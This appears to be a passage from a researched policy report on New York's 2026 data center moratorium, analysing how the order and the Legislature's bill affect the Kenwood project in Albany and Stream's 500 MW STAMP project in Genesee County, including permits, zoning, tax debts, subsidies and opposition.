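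EKG can also fairly say it approached residents early. It had filed no formal applications when it met about 75 people, including members of the city's Common Council and the County Legislature, at the West Hill Community Center. By then, its subsidiary had spent months negotiating with community groups over water, air quality and utility costs, according to *New York becomes first state to halt data center growth* (2026), a report on the order by the engineering news site Electronics360. In a statement on the pause, Guild Ventures said that it supported proper regulation and that Kenwood, with its limited water use and "no air impacts", was a model other developers could follow.

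### The opponents' case

Bryan Paz-Hernandez, who helps run the activist group No Kings Collective Albany, asked at the August meeting how many megawatts the data center would use. The developers said that studies were under way and that they had no specific number. He then asked how they could claim that electricity costs would not go up if they did not know how much electricity they would need.

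Early in a project, a developer may not know which customers will rent the computers or how densely it will pack them, so some uncertainty about power demand is normal. But EKG had given the grid operator one figure in November and the public another in June. Elghanian said at the same meeting that the company had waited to come forward until "we've done our engineering". If the engineering was far enough along to promise that rates would not rise, EKG should have been able to give at least a range. The missing number also weakens the city's bargaining position, because the state's September guidance suggests asking for at least $1 million per megawatt. That would have come to $180 million under the November request and $100 million under the June plan.

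Paz-Hernandez was glad that the cooling system would use less water and make less noise than those at other data centers, but he remained "very much against this" because of the electricity use, the environmental effects and his doubts that the housing would be affordable.

EKG's representatives said the apartments would be "marketed to working class folks", but that statement does not limit rents or reserve apartments for people below a certain income. In June, Elghanian said affordable housing on the site would not work financially without subsidies, which gives more reason to doubt that the apartments would be affordable. A written agreement with rent limits would remove that doubt.

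Other residents object to putting an industrial use close to homes. An online petition of July 3, *Stop new data centers in Albany County, New York*, opposes the change to light industrial zoning. It argues that people in Albany have fought for years to undo the harm to minority residents forced to live in industrial areas, and questions why the city would create another in the South End, the neighborhood around the site. It also warns of constant noise and predicts a "bait and switch" in which EKG builds the data center but not the housing, shops or labs. The petition had only 96 signatures, and some of its evidence, such as jars of brown water shown at town meetings elsewhere, has little bearing on an air-cooled building in Albany. The objection to the zoning is stronger because it does not depend on how other data centers have performed.

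A second petition, *Stop The Data Center*, focuses on who would benefit. Its demands include no tax breaks or public incentives, full disclosure of contractors and hiring plans, and public meetings with residents before any approvals. The signers say they are not against technology. Ian Cummins, an Albany resident, made a similar argument at a protest outside the city's planning department shortly before the Legislature voted. He told WAMC that the data center would draw resources out of Albany without directly benefiting its residents (*Data center regs advance as opposition to Albany site grows*).

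Opponents kept organizing after the state's pause began. Third Act's *Kenwood Data Center Site Fight* announced an October 19 forum on the project's risks, finances and approval process. Third Act organizes Americans over 60 for political causes. The scheduled speakers included Alesandra Payne, who founded the Albany Responsible Development Coalition and lives in nearby Mt. Hope; Kasey Charles, a housing organizer from the South End; and a retired engineer who had looked after the data center at RPI, a local university.

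Some neighborhood groups have not taken a side on the data center itself. Representatives of the Albany South End Community Collaborative and the Reimagine Albany Coalition welcomed the state's pause because it left more room for community engagement and transparency.

U.S. Representative Paul Tonko, the Democrat who represents Albany, has not taken a position on the project either. While EKG was holding its community meetings, he said that data centers "should be built in communities that want them", according to WAMC's *Tonko on Kenwood*. He thought communities should weigh the effects on water, emissions and utility bills for themselves. Tonko has also introduced the Power for the People Act, which would make data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they require. It would give grid priority to data centers that create jobs, supply their own power and reduce pollution. The bill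 would address the gap that a separate meter leaves, but it was still with a House committee.

Tonko's principle is difficult to apply in Albany because the people nearest to Kenwood would live with the noise and traffic, while taxpayers across the city and county would share any revenue. The city has no referendum planned, so its vote on rezoning will be the closest thing to a decision by the community.

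### Whether the order covers Kenwood

Within days, people in Albany began asking what the order meant for Kenwood. *What does moratorium mean for future of Kenwood data center in Albany?* (Ashley, 2026) addressed the question on WAMC three days after the signing. The answer depends on the order's four-part test of size, purpose, state permits and paperwork.

The data center would be far above the 50 MW threshold at 180 MW, and twice the threshold at the 100 MW that EKG mentioned in June. The Albany editorial noted that EKG did not consider the project "hyperscale", but the order uses megawatts to decide which projects it covers. The June plan spread the data center over three buildings, though EKG had made a single 180 MW request to the grid operator for the site.

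It is less clear whether the order, which covers facilities of 50 MW or more, applies to the August plan. If EKG halved the building and kept the power per square foot of its 100 MW plan, the data center would use exactly 50 MW. If the 180 MW request matched the 500,000-square-foot design, half of it would be 90 MW. The August building is also well above the 150,000 square feet that Cuddy & Feder gives as typical for 50 MW. These are rough guides, because power per square foot depends on how densely the machines are packed and how much of the floor is left for offices and equipment. They suggest that the August plan is probably at or above the threshold, but that a modest design change could bring it below.

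The order's exemption for research probably won't apply. EKG plans research labs on the campus, but their presence alone would not qualify a data center that mostly serves commercial customers. The exemption could apply if EKG signed a university or a hospital as the main user.

The need for state permits is the least certain part. The order affects Kenwood only if the project needs a discretionary permit from DEC. EKG's low-water design might reduce that need, since an air-cooled data center that buys a little city water wouldn't need a state permit to pump from a river. But Davis Wright Tremaine also lists air and stormwater permits among those the pause may cover. Construction across a large part of 76 acres would create runoff, and large data centers usually keep diesel generators for power failures, which can need an air permit. If Guild Ventures' promise of "no air impacts" means it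 has found another source of backup power, that would strengthen its legal position and benefit its neighbors.

EKG could not avoid the pause by describing the project to DEC as a technology campus. The agency may require applicants to state in writing whether their application relates to a data center, according to *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a law firm's alert to the construction industry (Kosek and Lee, 2026). DEC can require this statement before it decides whether an application is complete.

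EKG said in August that it had submitted no formal applications, so it could not have had a complete one on July 14. The Kenwood proposal therefore does not qualify for the exception for applications that DEC had already found complete.

Assuming that no exemption applies, this leaves only one combination in which the state would hold up the project:

| Data center's maximum power | Needs a discretionary DEC permit | Needs no discretionary DEC permit |
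|---|---|---|
| 50 MW or more | DEC holds the application until the state study ends | The pause does not apply |
| Under 50 MW | The pause does not apply | The pause does not apply |

Whether the pause applies to the Kenwood proposal depends mostly on the finished data center's maximum power demand and on which DEC permits EKG needs. The demand figure should become public soon if the project goes ahead, because EKG will have to tell the grid operator if it no longer wants 180 MW, and the city could hardly assess the project without it. Even a figure just under 50 MW would not settle the question permanently, because Hochul and the Legislature could still agree on a lower threshold.

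### Would the pause delay a 2028 opening?

EKG wants the data center to be running in December 2028. The state's order has no end date, but the governor's target for ending the pause is July 2027, which WAMC's August report gives as the end date. If the pause ends then, EKG would have 17 months to obtain any DEC permits and finish construction.

If the study finishes on time, the pause might delay EKG very little. In August, the company was still weeks or months from applying for its zoning changes, which it can pursue while DEC permits are paused. A city review that ran into the summer of 2027 would overlap with most of the pause anyway. But if the study runs into 2028 and EKG needs a DEC permit to start building, a December 2028 opening would be very hard to achieve.

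The grid connection could take longer than either. Infrasure lists a target of about 24 months for the grid operator's studies but reports that they have typically taken more than 42. Counting from November 2025, EKG's studies would end in late 2027 if they met the target and in May 2029 if they took 42 months. These estimates are a weak guide because the website treats the project as a power plant, and large customers may go through a different process. Still, they suggest that December 2028 was an ambitious date even before Hochul signed the pause.

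### Rezoning Kenwood

EKG needs the city's approval whether or not the state's pause applies. Albany zones the property as a mixed-use campus, and EKG wants it rezoned as light industrial, which would allow a data center and a broader technology campus. The Real Deal reported that the project needs at least two revisions to the city's zoning regulations and many other approvals.

Deborah Zamer, who chairs the Common Council's committee on planning and land use, told WAMC shortly before the June 4 vote that the city had no zoning category for data centers. She said the council would first review how the city classifies land uses. If Albany's officials interpret the lack of a category as ruling out data centers, as Portland's attorney did with that town's law, EKG would need the council to add data centers to the code and change the zoning map for Kenwood. That would fit The Real Deal's count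 of at least two revisions.

The lack of a category gives the council some power over the project. Before it has to vote on EKG's request, it can decide where data centers may go and what limits on noise or size they must meet. It could also keep them out of Kenwood altogether. Zamer said she wanted to protect neighborhoods from industrial centers that residents do not want near their homes, and she was looking for more ways to involve the public. Another member, Meghan Keegan, brought up protections for nonresidential areas such as the Warehouse District. Rules that only kept data centers away from housing could steer them there.

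Council members also discussed a moratorium on data center permits in the city, but when WAMC reported on it, this was a suggestion and the details were still open. Unlike the governor's order, a city moratorium could stop local approvals at Kenwood, and the council could make it cover a 45 MW data center or one that needs no DEC permit. Albany's council, unlike Portland's board, faces a developer who is preparing to ask for a zoning change, so a moratorium would at least give it time to finish its new rules before it has to respond.

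For residents, the light industrial zoning may matter as much as the data center. Zoning usually stays with the land when a project fails or an owner sells. If the council rezoned Kenwood and EKG then dropped the data center, the company or a later buyer might be able to build something else the new zoning allows. Guild Ventures' warehouse listing in May shows that this is realistic. The petition's author feared a data center without the promised housing, but the city could also end up with a distribution center instead of either. The council could reduce that risk by limiting the uses it allows on the site or by tying its approval to a particular plan.

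EKG would put 300 apartments on land that it wants the city to classify as light industrial. The petition's author thought nobody should have to live in such a zone. EKG might answer that modern labs and offices are quieter than the word "industrial" suggests. A detailed site plan would show how far the apartments would be from the cooling equipment and how much noise would reach them.

The city would also have to review the environmental effects before approving a rezoning, since SEQRA applies to local governments as well as state agencies. The statewide study will not replace that review, which would be the natural place to test EKG's claims about water, air, noise and electricity. The Albany editorial advised the city not to hurry, and the city has little reason to hurry while EKG cannot say how much power the data center will need.

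### Unpaid taxes and a $3 million valuation

The property also has a large tax debt, which the June editorial put at $8 million. The editorial urged the county not to give EKG a generous deal. The unpaid taxes were already above $2 million in 2020, before EKG's plan, when Kenwood Commons owned the land. Westfair Online's report on that company's bankruptcy also mentions $8.1 million, but that was a separate debt to a lender.

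According to Albany County's *Delinquent Tax Lists*, an owner can arrange to pay overdue taxes in installments until the county obtains a foreclosure judgment. After that, the county no longer accepts payment, and the owner can lose the property. The county also warns anyone buying a listed property to check what is owed on it before closing. EKG therefore has a strong reason to reach an agreement early, and lenders would probably want one before lending hundreds of millions of dollars for construction.

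The county has to decide whether to insist on the full amount at once. If it does, it may get its money, or it may end up owning a fire-damaged campus that one developer has already abandoned. If it accepts less, residents who pay their own taxes on time could reasonably object, especially since EKG is promising public revenue. EKG has claimed that the site might someday produce $190 million in state and local taxes over ten years, but that claim was about the June plan, in which the data center was twice the size. The editorial called the figure vague and speculative.

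A drop in the property's valuation has sharpened the dispute. In a WAMC commentary on November 16, *Proposed Albany data center's property value drastically dropped. Why?*, Paz-Hernandez (2026) asked how the city had arrived at a revised figure of $3 million, one sixth of what Kenwood Commons paid in 2017. The fire may explain the drop, since burned buildings can cost more to clear than they are worth, and a low value might be correct for the land in its present state. But a lower valuation normally means a lower tax bill, so residents have good reason to ask for the calculation, particularly when the owner expects to build a project worth at least $570 million there.

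The $8 million debt reported in June is also more than two and a half times the new valuation. If the property would sell for close to $3 million, the county could not recover the full debt by foreclosing on it and selling it, which would give EKG more leverage in any negotiation. The debt was still unresolved on December 3, when Ashley (2026) reported in *Proposed Albany data center could be held up* that millions of dollars in unpaid taxes might make it harder for the owner to build.

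## Developers' objections and the Genesee County project

When Hochul signed the order, no developer had filed a formal application for Kenwood or for Portland's golf course. But Stream Data Centers, a Dallas company, had submitted a full application to the local planning board in February for a 500 MW data center in Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester. The case against the pause is strongest for a project like this, because the developer has already committed money to a particular site.

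### What business and labor said about the pause

Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents companies including Google and Meta, said the pause would hurt the state's economy. Its president, Julie Samuels, called twelve months "far too long" and predicted that companies would "move their investments elsewhere", according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). She welcomed the governor's attention to energy demand and offered to help with the rules, but objected that the state would stop issuing permits while it wrote them.

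After the Legislature passed its bill in June, Graham Coates, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, said the most important issue was that data centers "need to be built as quickly as possible". Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects* quotes him along with Jason Bell of the real estate company JLL, who called data centers "the plumbing" that new technology and manufacturing need. Bell thought the public was misinformed about data centers' costs and that developers could already answer many of the complaints with closed-loop cooling, which reuses its water, and direct contracts for power. If he is right, the pause delays construction to study problems engineers already know how to solve. But developers don't have to use the better equipment unless a rule or a contract requires it, which is one reason to write the rules first. Sheri Bonstelle, a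 real estate lawyer, told Bisnow that a one-year pause would be "a reasonable break".

The plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the United Association, said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs". Construction unions have more at stake than a data center's future staff. Stream's project would employ 1,200 construction workers over five years but only 125 people once it opened, according to Rivers (2026), in *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers*. Hochul tried to reassure labor by asking for state guidance that favors prevailing wages, apprenticeships and local hiring, but those terms won't help pipefitters until a project starts. Most of the work will only be delayed if Stream waits out the pause but will be lost if Stream leaves, so the union's claim depends on the same prediction as Samuels's.

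There is no convincing estimate of the investment at risk. Bisnow reported $10 billion of data center projects due by 2030, much of which a moratorium could stop. Stream's project alone would cost $19.4 billion, so the statewide total must leave out a large part of what developers have proposed. Bisnow also counted 51 large electricity users, some of them factories, that wanted to connect to the grid by 2030, but only one was under construction. The pause would lengthen what was already a wait of years for most of the others.

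The lack of a fixed end date is harder to defend. *Effective Immediately* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Barclay Damon, said the pause would last until the state completed its environmental study. A developer can plan for a fixed twelve-month delay by rescheduling contractors and renegotiating loans. It is much harder to promise a tenant an opening date when the delay depends on a study that had reached only a draft scope by the fall. Hochul could remove this objection by setting an end date, but then DEC might have to resume processing permits before the study was done.

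### How far Stream had got by July

The site is the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), 1,250 acres in the rural town of Alabama. The Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC), a public agency that offers tax breaks to attract employers, owns and markets the park. Some 15 years of planning and $100 million in state grants had brought commitments from just two companies, according to Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025). One of them, the hydrogen company Plug Power, then canceled its plans.

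Stream first proposed a 250 MW data center costing $6.32 billion, which GCEDC approved in March 2025 with $472 million in tax breaks. That July, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose territory borders the park, and the Sierra Club sued over the environmental review. GCEDC withdrew its approvals in September. The Nation's Chief Roger Hill called the withdrawal "a huge win", while GCEDC's president, Mark Masse, said Stream had found a chance to build something larger. BTPM NPR (2025) reported both explanations, which are compatible because a bigger project would have needed new approvals anyway.

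The second proposal, in December 2025, doubled the power to 500 MW and increased the floor area from 900,000 to 2.2 million square feet. Stream is an affiliate of the private equity firm Apollo Global Management, and a nondisclosure agreement keeps the tenant's name secret, according to The Real Deal's *Proposed $19.4B NY data center faces infrastructure, community hurdles*. In its application, Stream identified the tenant only as a Fortune 50 company. Stream hoped to start construction in 2026, begin operating in 2027 and finish in 2030, according to the local news site Orleans Hub's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County*.

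Unlike EKG in Albany, Stream did not need a rezoning. The Town of Alabama (2026) told residents it had created the site's technology district for such large projects. The town's consultants listed the remaining steps in a May memo, *Planning Board Meeting* (Reilly, Ballou and Klavoon, 2026). The table combines their list with later reports.

| Step | Who decides | Position when Hochul signed the order |
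|---|---|---|
| Technology zoning | Town Board | In place |
| Environmental review of the whole park | GCEDC | Finished in 2012, amended in 2016 |
| Environmental decision on this data center | GCEDC | Pending |
| Town's own environmental findings | Town Board and Planning Board | Draft prepared in May |
| Host community and construction agreements | Town Board | In preparation |
| Site plan | Planning Board | Hearing held May 4; no approval |
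| Tax exemptions | GCEDC | Hearing held March 19; no approval |
| State environmental permits | DEC | Application not yet complete, according to opponents |
| Building permit | Town | Waiting on the steps above |

Masse said on June 3 that construction could begin within weeks if local governments approved the project. But the town couldn't act until GCEDC made its environmental decision, and if GCEDC asked for a supplemental impact statement, Stream would have to wait for that as well. Masse still had some reason for optimism. The Town of Alabama's *WNY STAMP* page shows that the Planning Board had draft findings and draft site plan conditions for its June 1 meeting, and a board does not usually draft conditions for a project it expects to reject.

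On the day of the signing, reporters asked the governor's office about the Genesee County project. A member of Hochul's staff said that if projects "still need" discretionary DEC permits, "we do expect this to impact them," according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*. GCEDC's spokesperson said its lawyers were reading the order.

The order probably does cover Stream's 500 MW data center, which is ten times the threshold. In Orleans Hub's *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026), a group that supports the Nation said that DEC had not yet found Stream's application complete. It remains unclear which permits Stream needs. As at Kenwood, the questions include stormwater, since construction would disturb about 130 acres, and backup generators. DEC's commissioner, Amanda Lefton, had worried about diesel generators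 at the site in November 2025, but by June Masse was describing a single propane generator for each building. That change might reduce the need for an air permit.

Masse had called the Legislature's bill an "egregious infringement on our local decision-making rights." Hochul's order interferes less directly, because GCEDC and the town can still approve the project. The difference may be small for Stream if it still needs state permits.

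### Plug Power's land sale

Plug Power, based in Bethlehem, just outside Albany, does not build data centers. It had planned a hydrogen plant at STAMP and still held the land when it dropped the plan. In March 2026 it agreed to sell the site to Stream for $132.5 million, according to Baxtel's *Stream* page.

On July 13, the day before Hochul signed the order, Plug announced a price of $142 million and a later deadline of March 31, 2027, for closing the sale. WSKG's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* attributes the new deadline to "regulatory issues". Stream may have agreed to pay the extra $9.5 million in exchange for more time, though WSKG gives no reason for the increase.

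In a video message that day, Plug's chief executive, Jose Luis Crespo, said he supported rules to protect the grid and taxpayers. He opposed the moratorium because he thought New York could meet those goals "without slowing projects already underway that bring investment and jobs". He added that the sale was still pending and that Stream had committed more than $21 million to it, about 15% of the price.

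Crespo's argument is about fairness to companies that made plans under the old rules. This concern is reasonable, and the Legislature's bill partly addresses it by exempting projects already under construction. That exemption would not help Stream, which had not started building. To satisfy Crespo, the state would have to exempt projects still seeking approval, and a 500 MW data center would then not have to meet the standards Hochul wanted to write for that kind of facility.

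Plug's interest in the outcome goes beyond the land, because it hopes to sell hydrogen power to data centers and it needs cash. The company lost nearly $1.7 billion in 2025. EconoTimes' *Plug Power Sees Q3 Revenue Growth Above 10% and Reaffirms 2026 Goal* (2026) gives the company's preliminary figures, which show about $134 million in unrestricted cash at the end of September after Plug used $28 million in three months. The sale price exceeds that cash. At the same rate of spending, Plug would still have about $78 million at the end of March, so the delay strains its finances but does not immediately threaten its survival.

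The pause affects Plug through its contract to sell land to Stream. Plug needs no data center permit of its own, but the land is worth $142 million to Stream only if Stream can build there. When permission becomes uncertain, Stream has reason to postpone the closing, which delays Plug's payment. Plug announced the new deadline a day before the order, so the order can't have caused it. But the company evidently expected a moratorium, since Crespo was already arguing against one. The unfinished local reviews could also have been among the "regulatory issues".

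The new deadline is another problem for both companies because it falls 15 weeks before the first anniversary of the order. If the pause lasts the full year, Stream will have to buy the land before it knows the state's new standards, negotiate another extension or drop the purchase. A longer study would make that choice harder.

Stream and Plug also had a deal in Texas, where Stream agreed to pay up to $76.5 million for 66 acres and a 164 MW grid connection. They expected to close at the end of July, and on July 30 Olney Enterprise's *Stream-Plug Power Deal Moves Young County Data Center Closer to Reality* (2026) reported that Plug was close to finalizing the sale. The Texas sale was advancing while the New York closing slipped into the next year, which is the kind of contrast Samuels had in mind. But Stream was pursuing both sites before the order and had not given up on New York, so the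 Texas purchase is weak evidence that the pause drove investment away.

GCEDC also faces financial risk. Plug was originally going to pay for a 600 MW substation at the park. After it pulled out, the state let GCEDC put a $56 million grant toward the work. Stream has agreed to contribute $50 million, according to *Let's Talk About STAMP* (rachbarnhart, 2026), a newsletter post by a Monroe County legislator. The legislator also writes that Genesee County officials hope fees from the project will help pay for water infrastructure. If Stream left, the county would have to find other money for the substation and water infrastructure or scale back its plans.

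### What opponents say about the delay

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation would consider the loss of this investment a success. Its members hunt and gather food and medicinal plants in the Big Woods, an old-growth forest beside the park. They fear constant noise and light from the data center and polluted runoff in a creek that crosses their territory. NY Renews' campaign page, *Kathy Hochul's Monster Data Center*, puts the building half a mile from the reservation, while The Real Deal puts it one mile away. The Iroquois National Wildlife Refuge is also nearby.

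The Nation's Council of Chiefs also says that building STAMP violates the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which guarantees the Nation "free use and enjoyment" of its lands. The Council made this claim in a statement on November 11, the treaty's anniversary. In the same statement, published in *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026), the Council objects that Stream's second proposal is larger than the first and closer to the Big Woods.

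Masse disputes much of the environmental case. He said in June that the project would displace little wildlife and that early results from the noise studies, which were still under way, were within local limits. Even if the final results are too, limits set for human neighbors may not protect hunting. "Animals are sensitive to it and we're sensitive to it as well," the Nation's spokesperson, Grandell Logan, told Investigative Post.

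Opponents can reasonably reply that GCEDC could have reduced the delay by starting a deeper review earlier. DEC recommended one in January, almost six months before the order. It wrote that the potential effects of data centers "do not appear to have been adequately addressed" in the study of the park, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has ‘conflict of interest’ in data center* (2026). GCEDC argued that its 2012 assessment and later amendments were enough and that each new project needed only a limited review. The Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation said in July that GCEDC had still refused to do the fuller study and urged it to do one during the pause. If GCEDC had started in January, it could have finished much of the work before Hochul signed the order. Stream would still have faced the state's hold, but it would have had less left to do afterward.

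The Nation had wanted DEC to lead the review because GCEDC would profit from an approval. DEC could have taken over but chose not to. GCEDC's fee depends on the project's cost, and NY Renews puts the fee at $146 million. GCEDC's spokesperson, Earl Wells III, replied that any agency in charge would benefit, including the state, which has made STAMP a regional priority. Wells has a fair point about the state's motives, but GCEDC still has a conflict of interest because it would approve the environmental review, grant the tax breaks and collect the fee.

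The subsidy request weakens the argument about jobs. Stream wants about $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions, half from the state and half from local governments, and a $31 million reduction in mortgage tax. That comes to $1.46 billion, or $11.7 million for each of the 125 permanent jobs. Edwards Vacuum, the park's other company, expects to employ 600 people with 7 MW of electricity. Stream would employ about a fifth as many with 500 MW, leaving about 93 MW for all future tenants combined. DEC asked how the project would help a park that was supposed to support 9,000 jobs.

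GCEDC responds that the data center would bring local governments about $700 million over 30 years. The local share of the sales tax exemption is slightly larger, at $716 million. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the county would never collect that sales tax if Stream built elsewhere. But if Stream would come with a smaller exemption, local governments are offering too much. Hochul's plan to repeal the state exemption for very large data centers could force Stream to show how much of the subsidy it needs.

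Local opposition has been heavy. NY Renews' *April 8 Update and Call to Action* reports that about 300 people came to the March 19 hearing on the tax breaks, which ran past midnight, and that all but two speakers opposed them. That account may be biased because NY Renews is a campaign organizer, and people who favor a project are less likely to sit through a five-hour hearing. Objections also came from outside Genesee County. Six Democratic members of the Monroe County Legislature wrote to the electric utility RG&E and their county's water authority to request briefings, since the project would depend on both.

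Some supporters of the Nation doubt that the order will help much. Ironcloud (2026), in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, argued a week after the signing that the moratorium gives an appearance of accountability without the structural change needed to enforce it. The Allies group was more positive and called the order an "appropriate response". Neither position requires the Nation to accept the data center once the state has written its standards. Projects that meet those standards can go ahead, according to a press release from the governor's office in Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026).

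### No approval by late 2026

By November 11, local officials had still not approved the second proposal. The Nation said in a statement that day that opponents had "thus far succeeded in delaying this project" and that "the threat remains". It asked Hochul to stop the data center permanently and asked state officials to halt further permits and subsidies for the park.

The order can explain only part of this delay. It put DEC's permits on hold, but GCEDC could have made its environmental decision at any time after July 14, and the town could then have voted on the site plan. In early June, Masse had spoken of weeks, but five months later the same local steps were unfinished. Officials may have seen little reason to hurry while the state permits were on hold, or the volume of objections may have slowed them. The Nation counts more than 17 hours of testimony and 3,500 written comments.

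The Nation and the Sierra Club dismissed their 2025 lawsuit "without prejudice", so they can sue again. A new approval without a supplemental impact statement would be an obvious one to challenge, because DEC has already said in writing that the older review looks inadequate. In its November statement, the Nation did not mention a new suit or a DEC permit decision.

On December 4, the trade site Compute Forecast published an article headlined "New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project". The order contains no exemption for Stream, and the article describes the data center as a proposal and an important test of the state's restrictions. The headline may refer to the local reviews, which the order allows to continue. By then, Stream almost certainly could no longer start construction in 2026, as it had hoped, and Plug had less than four months left to close its sale.

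## The case for a stricter pause

Many opponents of data centers thought Hochul had done too little. No Kings Collective Albany, which opposes the Kenwood project, called the order "both a step in the right direction and wildly insufficient". Most of these critics wanted her to keep the order and also sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act, because it would pause smaller projects and put lasting rules into law.

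### Who asked Hochul to sign the bill

Albany's Common Council had backed the pause in the Legislature's bill by July 7, a week before Hochul issued her order, according to *Albany council supports statewide data center construction pause* (Ashley, 2026). The council cannot bind the governor, and supporting the bill does not commit its members to vote a particular way on rezoning Kenwood. Senator Pat Fahy, who represents Albany, co-sponsored the bill, WAMC reported in June.

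The city council in Auburn, in the Finger Lakes, passed a similar resolution on July 9. The resolution cited a 43% rise in New York's residential electricity rates between 2020 and 2025, according to CNY Signal, a local news site. That increase explains why residents worry about their bills, but it does not show that data centers raised rates, because most of the large ones now proposed did not exist in those years.

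On July 13, more than 100 environmental, consumer, faith and community groups wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill immediately, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups to Gov. Hochul* (2026). The next day, she signed the order instead. Several groups claimed the order as a win and kept asking for the bill. In Alliance for Green Economy's *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits*, executive director Jessica Azulay called the order "a necessary and welcome first step". Earthjustice said the order would protect New Yorkers, "especially combined with" the bill.

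Public Citizen, a national consumer group, was harsher. In its *New York Governor Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Omits Stronger Climate Provisions*, policy counsel Clara Vondrich said Hochul "should not have bypassed" the bill and accused her of abandoning the bill's renewable energy target. That criticism is only partly fair. A governor can tell state agencies what to study and which permits to pause, but she would probably need a law to make private companies buy renewable power. She did not need a law to set the pause's threshold at 20 MW, so her choice of 50 MW is easier to criticize.

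### What the Legislature passed

The bill passed the Senate 44-16 and the Assembly 102-39 on June 4, largely along party lines, according to Newsday. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, sponsored it there, and Assemblymember Didi Barrett introduced it in the Assembly. *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (French, 2026) reports that the bill combines several earlier proposals, some of them by Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who had first wanted a three-year moratorium.

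Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, an alert by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, details the bill's terms. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* covers the order. The table uses a 35 MW data center as an example of a project between the two thresholds.

| Point | Hochul's order | The bill | Effect of the bill on a 35 MW project |
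|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause starts | 50 MW | 20 MW | DEC would have to stop issuing its permits |
| DEC approvals on hold | Discretionary ones | All new permits, registrations, licenses and other approvals | Even a routine registration would have to wait |
| Projects far enough along to escape | Application complete before July 14, 2026 | Construction started by the day the bill takes effect | A complete application would not be enough |
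| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care | Public research | A private hospital's data center could be on hold |
| Length of the pause | Until the state study ends | One year from signing | A fixed delay of a year |
| Public hearing on each project | No new requirement | At least one, in person, in the host community | The developer would have to hold one |
| Electricity and water rates | DPS considers ways to recover grid costs | New rate classes for large data centers | It would move into the new classes |
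| Renewable electricity | No fixed target | One third by 2030, two thirds by 2035 and 90% by 2040, starting at 5 MW | It would have to meet all three targets |
| Investment in the host community | Voluntary guidance | Mandatory program | The developer would have to pay for one |
| Construction labor and materials | Guidance on labor standards | Prevailing wages, apprenticeships, and American iron and steel | Contractors would have to comply |

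The bill would also set energy efficiency goals. Its community program would pay for things such as home energy upgrades and measures to reduce the effects on water and wastewater systems.

### Why 20 MW matters

Assemblymember Kelles argues in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that facilities below 50 MW "can still have significant economic and environmental impacts". A data center running at 20 MW uses as much electricity as about 13,000 space heaters. Its neighbors could hear its cooling equipment even if it did not meet the state's definition of hyperscale.

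The case for a 20 MW threshold is weaker if the main worry is the statewide grid. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that 28 large data centers were in the interconnection queue when the bill passed, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, or about 346 MW each on average. Some of these projects may be small, but most of the demand must come from proposals that the 50 MW threshold already covers. Lowering the threshold would therefore do more for people who live near a mid-sized data center than for the grid as a whole.

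The gap could matter in Rockland County, north of New York City, where DataBank wants to add 15 MW to its Orangeburg data center. Its attorney, Lino Sciarretta, said the order does not apply because the existing and new phases together would still be under 50 MW, according to RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*. The bill counts commonly owned facilities at the same site together, so the site would meet its definition of a large data center if the two phases total more than 20 MW. DEC might still have to decide whether the pause covers an expansion.

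At Kenwood, a 45 MW design would escape the order but not the bill.

### Permits, hearings and bills

The order and the bill also differ in which permits they put on hold, which could matter as much as the difference in threshold. Under the order, DEC can still issue ministerial approvals. Hodgson Russ gives the examples of registrations and coverage under an existing general permit, which sets standard conditions for many similar projects, and calls these approvals a "potentially significant path forward" for developers. The bill would block them during its moratorium, including for data centers above 50 MW. Like the order, it would not affect a project that needs no DEC approval.

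The bill would exempt projects already under construction on the day Hochul signed it, which gives developers of mid-sized data centers a reason to hurry. The longer she waits, the fewer of these projects the bill can stop. The developer of a 35 MW project, for example, could have used the months since June to get permits and break ground.

The developer of a large data center would have to hold a hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC could approve the project, and give residents 30 days' notice of the hearing. The notice would have to explain the project's expected energy and water use and list the public subsidies the developer had received or sought. This would help residents in places such as Albany, where developers came to a public meeting in August without a figure for how much power their project would use. The requirement would outlast the one-year moratorium,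 but it would not give residents a vote, and a developer could hold the hearing without changing the project.

A rate class is a group of utility customers who pay the same set of prices. Putting large data centers in their own class makes it easier for regulators to charge them, rather than other customers, for the costs they cause. The order only requires DPS to consider ways of doing this, while Kelles says the bill would require separate classes for electricity, drinking water and wastewater. But utilities would have until 2030 to file for the new electricity class, so a data center that opened in 2028 could operate for two years before its utility filed.

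### Where the order is stricter

Hochul's order could pause data centers of 50 MW or more for longer than the bill would. The bill's moratorium would end after one year, but DEC would have 18 months to finish its environmental report, so the agency could be approving data centers for up to six months without the study meant to inform its decisions. Hochul's open-ended hold avoids this problem, and Kelles said it encouraged her.

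If Hochul signed the bill on the last day of 2026 and left the order in place, a 35 MW project would be on hold until the end of 2027. A 500 MW project would have to wait until both pauses ended.

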